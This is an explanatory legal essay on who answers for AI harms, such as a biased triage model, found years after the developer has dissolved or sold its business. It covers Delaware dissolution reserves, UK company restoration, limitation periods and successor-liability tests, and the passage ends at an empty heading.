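# Accountability for AI harms discovered after the developer has dissolved or been acquired

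## What goes missing when an AI developer is gone before the harm is found?

Long-tail liability is liability for claims made many years after a product is sold. Makers of asbestos and of certain medicines faced it when people fell ill decades after exposure, and many asbestos makers went bankrupt before all the claims had come in. AI systems can produce similar claims. The developer, the company that trained or built a system and first supplied it, may close, go bankrupt or sell its business within a few years, before anyone notices the harm. What an injured person can then recover depends on company law, bankruptcy law and injury law, and on whether anyone kept the records.

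In an invented case, a hospital buys a triage model in year 0. The software reads a patient's symptoms and history and recommends how urgently a doctor should see them. In year 3 the developer sells its assets (the model, the brand, the data) to a larger company. In year 4 the developer pays its known debts, gives what is left to its shareholders and dissolves, ceasing to exist as a legal person. In year 8 an auditor compares the model's old recommendations with what later happened to the patients and finds that it had recommended too few urgent referrals for one group all along.

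One patient in that group was exposed in year 2, when she came to the hospital and the model scored her as non-urgent. The injury came some months later, when a disease that prompt treatment would have checked grew worse. She has known about the illness since then, but discovery, in the sense that matters for a claim, comes only in year 8, when she learns that something other than bad luck may explain it. The next step is attribution, which means separating the model's part from that of the nurse who accepted the score and that of the hospital that chose the cut-off for urgency. To sue, she needs a defendant that the law still recognises, a deadline that has not passed, and proof of what the model did in year 2 and what its developer knew. If she wins, she still has to collect the damages.

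By year 8 the patient may have lost three things: the defendant, the money to pay damages, and the evidence. The defendant was gone in year 4, and its money went to the shareholders. Evidence is lost as the buyer retrains the model and discards the old weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), a cloud account lapses, and the engineers who ran the tests take other jobs. Any of these losses can happen without the others. A company in liquidation is still a defendant, but it may be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The buyer may have plenty of money and all the old test results but owe the patient nothing. Or the developer may survive as part of a profitable group that has deleted every version of the model but the current one, so she could sue a company that can easily pay but would have very little evidence.

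Such a harm could plausibly go unnoticed for eight years. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies of these tools in real use, all of simple rule-based software. The tools ranked 2 to 17.2 per cent of patients as less urgent than they should have. None of the four research teams checked whether accuracy differed between groups of patients, although two had collected the data to do it, and none followed patients over time.

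### Why the harm can stay hidden

Latent harm is harm already done, or set in motion, that nobody can yet see or trace to its cause. A decision that goes against someone is much harder for them to notice than a car crash if they never learn it was made.

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile entered the care programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. This happened because the algorithm predicted the future cost of a patient's care. Less money is spent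 on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No patient could have detected the bias from their own case. The researchers could because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health outcomes, a combination they call a rare opportunity. When they published, some of the decisions in their data were about six years old.

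Psychological harm can go unnoticed because it builds up slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people converse with invented characters, and a second survey of 439 of them about twelve months later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. This evidence is weaker than the hospital study because almost two-thirds of the participants had dropped out by the second round, and something else in the users' lives may have driven both the chatbot use and the unhappiness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the research on AI companions mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Severe cases can develop faster. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority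 of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point, which leaves a claimant without a date of injury. Five months after the second survey closed, Character.AI entered bankruptcy, on 12 October 2026 according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes the company as facing several lawsuits from families.

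A flaw can also go unnoticed until a particular input triggers it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the person forward. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the error to collision-detection software in production since October 2021, so the flaw had gone unseen for two years. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Making that estimate took the company about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, and an outsider without the data and the software could hardly have done the same.

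### How late AI harms surface

The best general figure comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Where both the date a harm began and the date under which a database listed it were known, the median gap was 117 days. The middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days, so a quarter were about sixteen months or longer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving cars, though a few very late reports can raise a mean considerably. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a related figure for medical devices. It counted 43 recalls among 903 devices authorised by the FDA, the American regulator, at a median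 of 458 days after authorisation, regardless of when any injury occurred.

A lawyer for the triage patient would want to know how long after an injury someone traces it to a model, but none of these studies measures that. The 117-day figure is also slightly imprecise, because Allmendinger and colleagues dated a harm to 1 January when they knew only its year, which lengthens some of the gaps.

The larger distortion is in the opposite direction, because a harm that nobody has noticed has no listing date and so cannot lengthen the median. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a series of filters. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and report it, and the database's editors must then include it. Sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal English-speaking victim passes these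 filters easily, but slow harm mostly does not. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harm that accumulates. Automatic monitoring is of limited help. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 publicly documented AI failures (53 per cent) had set off no alert, and that people found them through audits, manual review or users' complaints. The sample is small and leans towards serious cases, so this percentage cannot be applied to AI systems in general.

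Good evidence shows that some AI harms surface years late, but there is almost none on how many do. Judging by the median, most recorded incidents probably come to light while the developer is still in business. An eight-year gap like the one in the triage case is far longer than most, and the databases are least reliable for gaps that long.

### What the patient would have to prove

If the patient does reach a court, her lawyers would probably consider negligence first. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury, so she must show what a careful developer would have done and that this one did not do it. For the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that checking the scores against clinical data for each group would have exposed the core problem before any hospital used the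 product. Who actually received care was visible only afterwards. To show that the triage developer skipped such a check, the patient needs its evaluation records: the tests run on the model, their settings and results, and the decisions based on them.

Under strict product liability, the producer pays if a defect in the product caused the injury, however careful the producer had been. Whether this rule covers AI depends on the country. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. In the European Union, a product-liability directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

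A product is defective, roughly, when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The defect may be in the design, the warnings or the manufacture of a single item. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, a test close to negligence. The algorithm in the hospital study had such an alternative, since it could have predicted illness instead of cost. But the researchers could propose this only because they knew what the algorithm predicted and from which data. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that defects are hard to identify in opaque systems involving several companies, and that such systems put claimants at a persistent disadvantage in obtaining evidence.

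Causation means that the triage patient would have escaped the harm without the fault or defect. Courts do not always have to look inside a model to decide this. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios also interviewed, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The triage patient has no such obvious error to point to, because one non-urgent score looks like ordinary judgement and the error appears only across thousands of scores.

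Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients in her group needed an urgent referral, and the model recommended one for only 20 patients, all of whom needed it. Of the 80 patients without a referral, 10 should have had one. If a court knows only that she belonged to the group and got no referral, the chance that the model should have recommended one for her is 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent. That is below the "more likely than not" standard that common-law civil courts generally apply. Her medical notes may prove that she was one of the ten. To prove that the model's flaw caused the missed referral, rather than a mistyped symptom or a nurse who overrode the score, she needs the hospital's logs and, ideally, the year-2 version of the model to run again.

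### How a developer can end

Who would hold that old version, and who would answer for it, depends on what became of the company. "Gone" covers several different events.

| Event | What happens | Where the old obligations usually sit |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | The company's legal existence ends | With nobody, unless the law still allows late claims |
| Liquidation | A liquidator or trustee sells what the company owns and pays creditors in a fixed order; dissolution often follows | With the company, against a shrinking pot of money |
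| Merger | Two companies become one | With the company that survives |
| Share purchase | A buyer acquires the owners' shares and the company carries on | With the same company, under a new owner |
| Asset sale | A buyer takes chosen property and leaves the company behind | With the seller, though courts make exceptions |
| Internal reorganisation | A corporate group moves models, staff or contracts between its own subsidiaries | With the subsidiary that incurred them, unless it transfers them |

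Real failures can mix these, as when Babylon, a British digital health company with its own AI triage tools, failed in 2023. Its American business went into chapter 7, the US form of liquidation, and administrators, the insolvency specialists who run a failing British company, took charge of two of its UK companies, according to HTN's *Digital-first care company Babylon puts two divisions into administration* (2023). One of the two, Babylon Partners, housed the symptom checker and the triage tools, the technology news site Sifted reported. The buyer, eMed (2023), announced that it had acquired a third company, Babylon Healthcare Services, outright, along with "certain assets" of the two in administration.

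Babylon also operated in Rwanda, where its service, babyl, delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023, according to a figure cited by Alamoudi and colleagues. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that babyl had 2.5 million registered users when it stopped in August 2023 because of its parent company's finances. None of these accounts reports an injury from the tools. But a Rwandan patient who began in 2026 to doubt a triage decision from 2022 would first have to work out which of these companies had been responsible for it and whether that company still existed.

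## Can a dissolved company still be sued?

Under the old common law, nobody could sue a dissolved company. Dissolution was its "civil death" and ended even pending lawsuits. Modern statutes keep a dissolved company in existence for a time so that it can settle its debts. The triage patient's prospects depend on how long that period lasts and whether anything remains to pay her.

### How a company winds up

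Many American technology companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* governs dissolution. The board and the shareholders vote to dissolve, and the company files a certificate with the state. From then on it may not carry on its business and exists only to wind up its affairs, which means bringing and defending lawsuits, selling its property, paying its debts and distributing what remains to its shareholders.

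The company may then publish a notice in newspapers and mail a copy to every claimant it knows of, giving them at least 60 days to send their claims. Anyone who receives the notice and does not reply loses the claim. If the company rejects a claim, the claimant has 120 days to sue. The company pays the claims it accepts and sets money aside for disputed claims and for some that have yet to appear. The shareholders get what is left. If there is too little money to pay every claim, claimants of equal rank share what is available in proportion to what the company owes them.

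The triage patient gets no such notice, because in year 4 neither she nor the developer knows that she has a claim. She has to rely on the reserve for unknown claims, which a Delaware company can set in two ways. It can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, to set a reserve reasonably likely to cover claims expected within five years of dissolution, which the court can extend to as many as ten. The court may appoint a guardian, at the company's expense, to argue for the absent claimants. Or the company can skip the notice and the court and set its own reserve, which must cover claims expected within ten years of dissolution. Directors who comply with either procedure are not personally liable to claimants. But Allen (1992) pointed out in *In re RegO Company* that a claimant can later argue that a reserve the company set for itself was too small, so the court procedure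 is safer for directors.

RegO made valves for liquefied-gas systems and had lost expensive lawsuits over accidents, some involving products that had been in service for 30 years. It sold its operating business in January 1989, dissolved three days later and proposed a trust of about $36 million for claimants. Actuaries had estimated that claims over products already made had a present value of $103 million to $116 million and that new claims would arrive until 2027. A later estimate, made for the guardian, was $58 million, still far more than the trust held. The company projected that paying every claim in full as it matured would empty the trust by 1996. Allen ruled that the plan could not put people with existing claims ahead of those whose injuries were still to come.

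A technology company has been through the same procedure. Yahoo disclosed massive data breaches only after it had sold its operating business to Verizon, according to Justia's *In re Altaba, Inc*. Bloomberg Law's *Yahoo Successor Altaba Must Keep $2.1 Billion Through Winding-Up* (2021) reported that Altaba, the company that remained after the sale, had to hold back more than $2 billion when it wound up. Most of this was for taxes, but $85 million was for "presently unknown future claimants".

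The triage patient could not count on a reserve like that. The law requires one only for claims that are likely "based on facts known to" the company. RegO had a long record of accidents from which actuaries could project future claims, but the triage developer has none. If it also never compared the model's accuracy across groups of patients, it knows nothing that makes her claim likely, and it may lawfully reserve nothing for her. A developer that had run the comparison and found the flaw would have to set money aside, so on this point the rule gives developers a reason not to check. Even in Altaba's case, the Delaware Court of Chancery called estimating this reserve "a particularly difficult task".

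### Delaware's three years, and what can outlast them

Under Section 278 of the Delaware Code, claimants have three years from dissolution to sue the company. A suit begun in that time continues until it is resolved, however long that takes. For the triage patient, the three years end in year 7, but she doesn't discover the harm until year 8.

Suing in another state may not help her. California sets no time limit on suing its own dissolved companies beyond the ordinary deadline for each type of claim. But the California Supreme Court held in *Greb v. Diamond Internat. Corp.* (2013) that this rule does not cover companies formed elsewhere. Walter Greb and his wife had sued a Delaware company over asbestos about three years and five months after it dissolved, and they lost.

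Nine months later, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a claim can survive the three years if the company still has property. *In the Matter of Krafft-Murphy Company, Inc* (Jacobs, 2013) concerned a plastering company that had also installed sprayed asbestos. It stopped work in 1991 and dissolved in 1999 without providing for future claimants. Its only remaining asset was liability insurance with unused cover. When people with asbestos diseases sued more than ten years after the dissolution, the company, whose insurers were directing its defence, asked the courts to dismiss the claims. A lower court had sided with the company, reasoning that because Delaware requires a reserve for ten years at most, all liability must end after ten years, and that insurance against a liability that no longer exists is worth nothing.

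The Supreme Court disagreed. Jacobs explained that the company loses its power to act when the three years end but still owes its debts, because the statute lets the Court of Chancery appoint a receiver "at any time" to take charge of its remaining property. The five-year and ten-year periods set how far ahead directors should plan. The procedure protects directors and shareholders who follow it, but not the company itself. An unused insurance policy counts as property even though it pays only if the company is found liable. The claimants could therefore have a receiver appointed and continue their suits, with the insurers paying any covered damages.

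Another Delaware ruling held that a claimant cannot use a receivership to get around the three-year limit when the company has no assets. To count as an asset, an insurance policy must also be capable of paying, as Zurn (2026) ruled in April 2026 in *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC*. Linda Cook had sued a gasket maker over her husband's fatal asbestos cancer, and the company dissolved nine months later. A receiver found 33 insurance policies that might have covered her claim, but Zurn concluded that none of them counted as an asset. Cook could not prove that two of them existed. The older ones had belonged to a previous owner of the business, which promised in 1981 to transfer them, but the list of policies was missing from the contract and nobody produced the transfer papers. One of the main insurers had gone into liquidation, and its deadline for claims passed in 2014, years before anyone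 sued the gasket company. Cook was asking the court to revive the company fully, which requires stronger proof than appointing a receiver does. Still, an AI developer that has changed hands once or twice could easily leave similar gaps in its insurance records.

### What the shareholders must give back

Whether the triage patient can recover any of the money that went to shareholders in year 4 depends on who set the developer's reserve. If the court set it, shareholders owe nothing on a suit that begins after the three years. If the developer set it, that cut-off does not apply, and each shareholder can owe either a proportional share of the claim or the amount they received, whichever is smaller.

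A shareholder who owned a tenth of the company and received $400,000 when it dissolved would owe at most a tenth of a $2 million claim, or $200,000. A tenth of a $10 million claim would be $1 million, so the shareholder would owe at most the $400,000 received. No shareholder has to return more than the dissolution paid them, even across all claims combined.

These limits only cap what shareholders could owe, and the patient would still have to show that they owe her anything. Allen thought it unclear whether a person whose claim arises after the winding-up has any right against shareholders, and courts in other states had disagreed. The patient is in a somewhat better position than the people in those cases, since the model harmed her before the developer dissolved. If a company pays its owners so much before dissolving that it becomes insolvent, creditors may also be able to recover the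 payment as a fraudulent transfer, and Allen held that the statutory limits do not protect shareholders from such a claim.

### A firmer bar, and a company brought back

The Model Business Corporation Act, an American Bar Association template that many states follow, cuts off late claims more completely than Delaware law does. A dissolved company can publish a notice telling unknown claimants to sue within three years (five in older versions). After that, they can sue neither the company nor its shareholders, even if the claim is based on an event after dissolution. Insurance does not preserve the claim either. Jacobs describes decisions under an Illinois statute that bars claims filed more than five years after dissolution. The courts held that the old policies had no value, because an insurer pays only when its policyholder is liable.

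In the United Kingdom, anyone with a potential legal claim against a dissolved company may ask a court to restore it to the register under the *Companies Act 2006*. If the court agrees, the law treats the company as if it had never dissolved. For most claims, the application must come within six years of dissolution, but there is no such limit for personal injury. Section 1030 of the Act defines personal injury to include any disease or impairment of physical or mental condition. That would cover the triage patient and probably someone whom a chatbot had driven into a psychiatric illness, but not someone who lost only money because a model wrongly turned down a loan application.

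The court must refuse to restore the company if the injury claim would fail anyway because the ordinary deadline for suing has passed. In deciding this, it must consider its power to exclude the time the company was dissolved when calculating that deadline. Restoration gives the claimant a defendant but does not automatically recover the money that went to shareholders, so here too she will usually need an insurer to pay.

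### When the triage claim dies

The ordinary deadlines for suing apply alongside these dissolution rules. A statute of limitations that ran from the date of injury would often expire before a person with latent harm knew of it. Most American states therefore apply some form of discovery rule, which starts the limitation period when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury and often also of its likely cause. A statute of repose sets a final deadline counted from the sale or supply of the product, even if nobody could have discovered the harm by then. Ten years is a common period for products in the American states that have such a statute. The European Union also uses ten years, with 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Where a statute of limitations and a statute of repose both apply, the claimant must sue before the earlier deadline.

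The discovery rule does not extend Delaware's three-year period for suing a dissolved company. The California Supreme Court noted in *Greb* that the period runs even if the injured person did not know of the injury.

Suppose the American deadlines in the triage case are two years from discovery and ten years from the sale in year 0. Both end in year 10. If the auditor had found the flaw only in year 11, the ten-year deadline, called a statute of repose, would have ended the claim a year before anyone knew of it. In the United Kingdom, a negligence claim for personal injury must start within three years of the date when the claimant knew, or should have known, the main facts, though a court can allow more time. A claim under the British statute on defective products ends ten years after supply, and it is unsettled whether software counts as a product under that statute.

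| Claim | Ends in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware developer with no insurance or other property | Year 7 | Three years after dissolution |
| Delaware developer with usable insurance, through a receiver | Year 10 | Two years after discovery and ten after the sale |
| Its shareholders, if the court set the reserve | Year 7 | Three years after dissolution |
| Its shareholders, if the developer set the reserve | Year 10 | The ordinary deadlines, with the cap on repayment |
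| Developer in a Model Act state that published its notice in year 4 | Year 7 | Three years after the notice |
| UK developer, restored to the register, for negligence | Year 11 | Three years after discovery |
| UK developer, restored to the register, for a defective product | Year 10 | Ten years after supply |

Every date after year 7 depends on discovery having occurred in year 8, and a defendant would contest that. If a court decided that she should have asked about the triage score when her illness worsened, a few months after her visit in year 2, a two-year limit would have expired by year 5.

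### Who should bear the loss

Directors and investors want an end date because without one it is never quite safe to return the company's money to investors. Under an early version of Delaware's rules, from 1990, companies had to provide for every claim likely to arise before the relevant statutes of limitations expired. Jacobs recounts that this meant no limit for injuries that surface decades later, and in 1994 the legislature substituted the five-year and ten-year periods. Insurers want an end date too, and the law firm Gordon Rees noted in *California Supreme Court Limits Suits Against Dissolved Corporations and Their Insurers* (2013) that *Greb* could let them "close the books" on dissolved companies.

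But after the end date, the injured person bears the loss. That seems fair for someone who knew of a claim and did nothing for three years, but the triage patient could not have sued by year 7, however careful they were. The company also chooses when that period starts. The plaintiffs in *Greb* argued that the defendant had lain dormant for almost two decades and then dissolved to cut off asbestos claims. The California Supreme Court answered that the policy question was for the legislature to decide.

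The case for cutting off late claims is much stronger for shareholders than for insurers. A shareholder may have spent the money long ago in good faith, whereas an insurer took premiums to cover this risk and keeps them if the claim is cut off. Delaware law since *Krafft-Murphy* comes close to drawing this distinction, at least for companies that use the court procedure. But it would do little for the triage patient if her developer's policy covered only claims made while it was in force, as policies bought by technology companies commonly do.

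The remaining possible defendant is whoever bought the business. Allen expected that if company law did not deal responsibly with people injured after a dissolution, courts would stretch successor liability rules to help them, and the fear of inheriting unknown claims would deter buyers.

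## When does the buyer of an AI company inherit its liabilities?

The triage developer sold its business in year 3, and by year 8 the buyer may be the only company involved that still has money. Whether the buyer owes the patient anything depends first on what it bought.

After a merger, the patient could sue the combined company, and after a share purchase she could sue the developer itself, under its new owner. But this was an asset sale, and a buyer of assets normally takes on only the seller's debts that it agrees to pay. In *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), a case about a defective ladder, the Supreme Court of California gave the usual justification, that the rule lets capital change hands freely. Courts make exceptions, but a bankruptcy court can often override them by letting a buyer take assets free of the seller's debts.

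SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 is the kind of deal that preserves the target's obligations. SpaceX paid in its own shares. Buyers often arrange such a purchase as a triangular merger, in which a new subsidiary of the buyer merges with the target. The buyer then owns a company that holds all of the target's property and debts. Under that arrangement, someone who discovered in 2030 that Grok had harmed them in 2025 would sue the subsidiary. SpaceX would not generally be liable merely as its owner, but it would be if xAI merged into SpaceX itself. This distinction would matter if the group later moved the models and staff out of the subsidiary but left the claims there.

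One deal can combine buying a company with buying only assets, as when eMed bought the failed Babylon business in 2023. eMed acquired one Babylon company outright, and that company kept its debts. Two others sold eMed only some of their assets, so their debts would normally have stayed with the administrators.

### The four traditional exceptions

*The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability in U.S. Distressed Asset Purchase*, by the lawyer Glenn West, lists four situations in which an American asset buyer can be liable for the seller's debts: the buyer agreed to take them on, the sale was meant to escape them, the deal was a de facto merger, or the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.

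A buyer's agreement to take on the seller's liabilities can be express or implied, and its wording matters. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976), the buyer's subsidiary had promised to pay all liabilities that appeared in the seller's balance sheets and other records. The defendants argued that the promise did not cover an accident five years later, and the court decided the case on other grounds. The triage patient's claim would not have appeared in any record in year 3. Arguing fraud is no more promising for her, because the buyer paid a fair price and nobody could have been trying to escape a claim that nobody knew about.

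A de facto merger is an asset sale that is a merger in substance. The Michigan court listed four signs of one: the business continues with the same management, staff and premises; the buyer pays in its own shares, so the seller's shareholders become part-owners of the buyer; the seller stops doing business and dissolves as soon as it can; and the buyer takes on the debts it must pay to keep the business running. A cash sale usually doesn't qualify because the seller's shareholders get no shares in the buyer. A start-up's sale comes much closer to qualifying if the start-up is paid in a larger company's stock and passes that stock to its investors.

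States disagree most about mere continuation. In California, the claimant must show that the buyer paid too little to pay the seller's creditors, or that the two companies shared an officer, director or shareholder. West notes that Delaware courts require the buyer to be the same legal entity as the seller, and that running the same business is not enough. Texas has abolished both mere continuation and de facto merger by statute.

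New York is more generous to claimants, as *Avamer 57 Fee LLC v. Hunter Boot USA LLC* showed in August 2025. Hunter Boot USA, the American arm of a British maker of rubber boots, rented offices in Manhattan. Two buyers divided its property. One took the footwear stock and the fixtures, the other the trademarks and domain names. Neither took on the lease, the rent stopped within months, and the landlord sued both. The trial court dismissed the suit, but an appeal court revived it. New York Civil Practice's *Contract law* (2025) lists the five factors that the appeal court considered, none of them decisive alone:

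- the buyer received all or substantially all of the assets;
- the sale left the seller effectively extinguished;
- the buyer took the same or nearly the same name;
- it kept some of the same officers, directors or employees;
- it carried on the same business.

West objects that nearly every sale of a whole business has all five features. The ruling is narrower than this objection suggests, because it only gave the landlord a chance to prove its case, and the claim was for rent. The judges split on another point that may matter more for AI. The majority held that a claimant can use this exception even when more than one company bought the assets, as New York Appellate Digest (2025) reports. An AI developer's business is easy to divide this way, with the weights going to one buyer and the brand to another.

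In California, the triage patient would fail on all four exceptions if the sale was for cash and the buyer and seller were unrelated. In New York, she could probably at least get to trial if the buyer kept the seller's name and some of its staff.

### Two wider tests

Some courts have allowed people injured by defective products to bring claims against the buyer even when none of the four exceptions applies. In July 1968, the Alad Corporation sold its plant, inventory, name and goodwill for more than $207,000 in cash. It dissolved in August, as the contract required. The buyer renamed itself Alad, kept the factory workers and sales representatives, and did not tell customers about the sale. In March 1969, Herbert Ray fell from a ladder the original company had made. No exception applied, but a California court held that the buyer could still be strictly liable.

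Under the product line test from *Ray v. Alad*, a company that takes over a manufacturing business and continues making the same line of products is strictly liable for defects in units sold before the takeover. The court gave three reasons. The sale had left Ray with almost no claim against the original ladder maker. The buyer had the designs, staff and know-how to estimate the risk from old ladders, and could insure against it and recover the cost in the price of new ones. The buyer was also profiting from the first Alad's reputation, which that company could not have enjoyed without being liable for its ladders.

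In *Ramirez v. Amsted Industries, Inc.* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted substantially the same test. A power press made in 1948 or 1949 injured Efrain Ramirez in 1975. Amsted had bought the business in 1962 from a company that had taken it over from the press's maker. Under the purchase contract, Amsted took on only the seller's liabilities that the contract listed. Amsted sold the business two months before the accident but agreed to cover the new owner's losses over older machines. The court held that Amsted could still be liable. It responded to the objection that so much time had passed by saying that only the legislature could set a final deadline.

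Under Michigan's continuity of enterprise test, courts look at the whole business instead of the product. Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press in 1969. The maker, Sheridan, had sold everything for $6.38 million in cash five years earlier and then dissolved. The Michigan court reasoned that an injured person is in the same position whether the buyer paid in cash or in shares. It therefore applied the criteria for a de facto merger without requiring payment in shares. It also considered whether the buyer had publicly presented itself as the old company.

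A claimant can use Michigan's test only if the old company can no longer pay. In *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard Machine Co* (1999), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected a claim against the latest owner of a business by a woman injured by a machine, who had already received $500,000 from an earlier owner. The court added that the seller's survival might not bar a claim against the buyer if the seller is only a shell or has too little money.

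Most states that have taken a clear position reject both tests. In *Successor Liability for Defective Products*, Cupp and Frost counted 19 states with only the traditional exceptions in mid-2006 and 12 with at least one wider test. The 12 include populous states such as California, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Michigan and New Jersey. New York's highest court rejected the product line test in June 2006 because it feared "economic annihilation" for small businesses and thought the legislature should decide on so large a change. The Utah Supreme Court rejected both tests in *Tabor v. The Metal Ware Corp* (2007) because it believed the four traditional exceptions protected consumers well enough. More recently, Illinois courts rejected the product line test in aircraft cases, according to *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly* (2017).

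Even in California, the test may not help the triage patient much, because it transfers only strict liability to the buyer. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc*, Sills (1999) refused to extend it to a negligence claim against a company that had bought the assets of a geotechnical engineering firm. If a court decides that AI software is a service, or that only negligence applies to it, the buyer inherits no liability under this test.

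The buyer would also argue that the model injured the patient in year 2, when the developer was still in business. In *Ray*, the court distinguished an older case in which a child was hurt almost three years before the sale and so had plenty of time to sue the maker. The patient could reply that she could not use that time if she did not know she had a claim, and that the court was worried specifically about claims that nobody could have known about when the company dissolved. The patient's argument seems better, but neither *Ray* nor *Ramirez* settles the question, because both men were injured after the sale. California courts have not applied the test often. David Stanley (1998), of the law firm Reed Smith, counted only two rulings in more than twenty years that had found a buyer liable under it.

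### The buyer's own duty to warn

A buyer that inherits nothing can still be liable for keeping quiet about a danger. The rule is in section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. It applies if the buyer services the old product, or has some similar relationship with the seller's customers from which it may profit, and if a reasonable company in its place would have given a warning. A reasonable company would do so when:

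- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble.

Utah adopted this rule in the same judgment that rejected the wider tests. Timothy and Debra Tabor had bought a food dehydrator in 1996 without knowing that its maker had recalled it as a fire hazard. Another company took over the product line in 1997, and in 1998 a fire, which the Tabors blamed on the dehydrator, destroyed their home. The court said that the acquiring company should warn not only retailers but also any users it could reasonably reach.

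Michigan law requires a closer connection. In *Foster*, the court said it was not enough that the buyer had the old customer list and the injured woman's employer had one of the buyer's business cards. Two earlier lawsuits over similar machines also did not show that the buyer knew of a defect, because nobody had proved one.

The relationship with customers should be easier to show for AI than for factory machinery, because a company that buys a hosted model usually keeps running and updating it for the same hospitals. But section 13 covers only harm caused by the buyer's failure to warn, and a warning in year 3 could not have prevented the triage patient's injury in year 2. A warning might have sent her to a lawyer while the developer still had money, but losing the chance to sue is probably not harm "to persons or property". The duty to warn would do more for patients who came to the hospital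 after the sale, and for any whose illness was still treatable.

### Four ways to take over an AI developer

These rules come from cases about ladders, presses and office leases, so applying them to AI is partly guesswork. The table assumes a cash price, no owners shared by the buyer and the developer, and a state that accepts the test. It also assumes, except in the last row, that the developer dissolves soon after the deal. It omits three traditional exceptions (agreement, fraud and de facto merger) because they depend on the contract, the motive and the form of payment rather than on what the buyer does with the model.

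| What the buyer does | Mere continuation, as in New York | Product line | Continuity of enterprise | Duty to warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the weights and brand and runs the model unchanged | Likely, if staff come too | Likely | Likely, if staff come too | Likely, once it should know of the flaw |
| Buys the weights and fine-tunes them | Possible | Likely if it sells the result as the same product | Possible | Likely, if it serves the old customers |
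| Buys only the data and trains a new model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Hires the staff and licenses the technology, leaving a shell | Possible, if the shell is empty | Unlikely, unless it takes over the old product | Possible, if the shell cannot pay | Unlikely, unless it takes over the customers |

The product line test fits an AI model that the buyer runs unchanged better than it fits a ladder, because Alad's buyer made new ladders to an old design, while the AI company's buyer supplies the same weights, including the flaw. The buyer is directly liable to patients the model harms after the sale, so inherited liability matters only for people harmed before it, like the triage patient.

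Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and the parties would dispute whether the changed model is still the same product. Courts have not insisted on an exact match. Cupp and Frost cite *Rawlings v. D.M. Oliver*, a 1979 California ruling that held a buyer liable although its product line was not identical to the seller's. A buyer that sells the fine-tuned model to the same hospitals, as the next version of the triage tool, looks much like Alad's buyer. If it instead drops the brand and turns the weights into a tool for insurers, it takes little of the goodwill that justified the rule. The patient would also have trouble showing what the year-2 version did if the fine-tuned model has replaced it.

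A company that buys only the data does not acquire the seller's product or reputation. Mississippi's product line test expressly requires a similar name and nearly all of the seller's assets, with only a corporate shell left behind, according to a ruling on FindLaw. If the buyer's new model learns from the old recommendations, it may well repeat the old flaw, but the buyer is responsible for that to its own patients, not the developer's. But this buyer may be the best placed to discover what happened, because it may hold the kind of records that let Obermeyer and colleagues find the bias in the hospital algorithm they studied. It would probably have no duty under section 13 to tell the old hospitals, because it has no dealings with them.

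### When a shell remains

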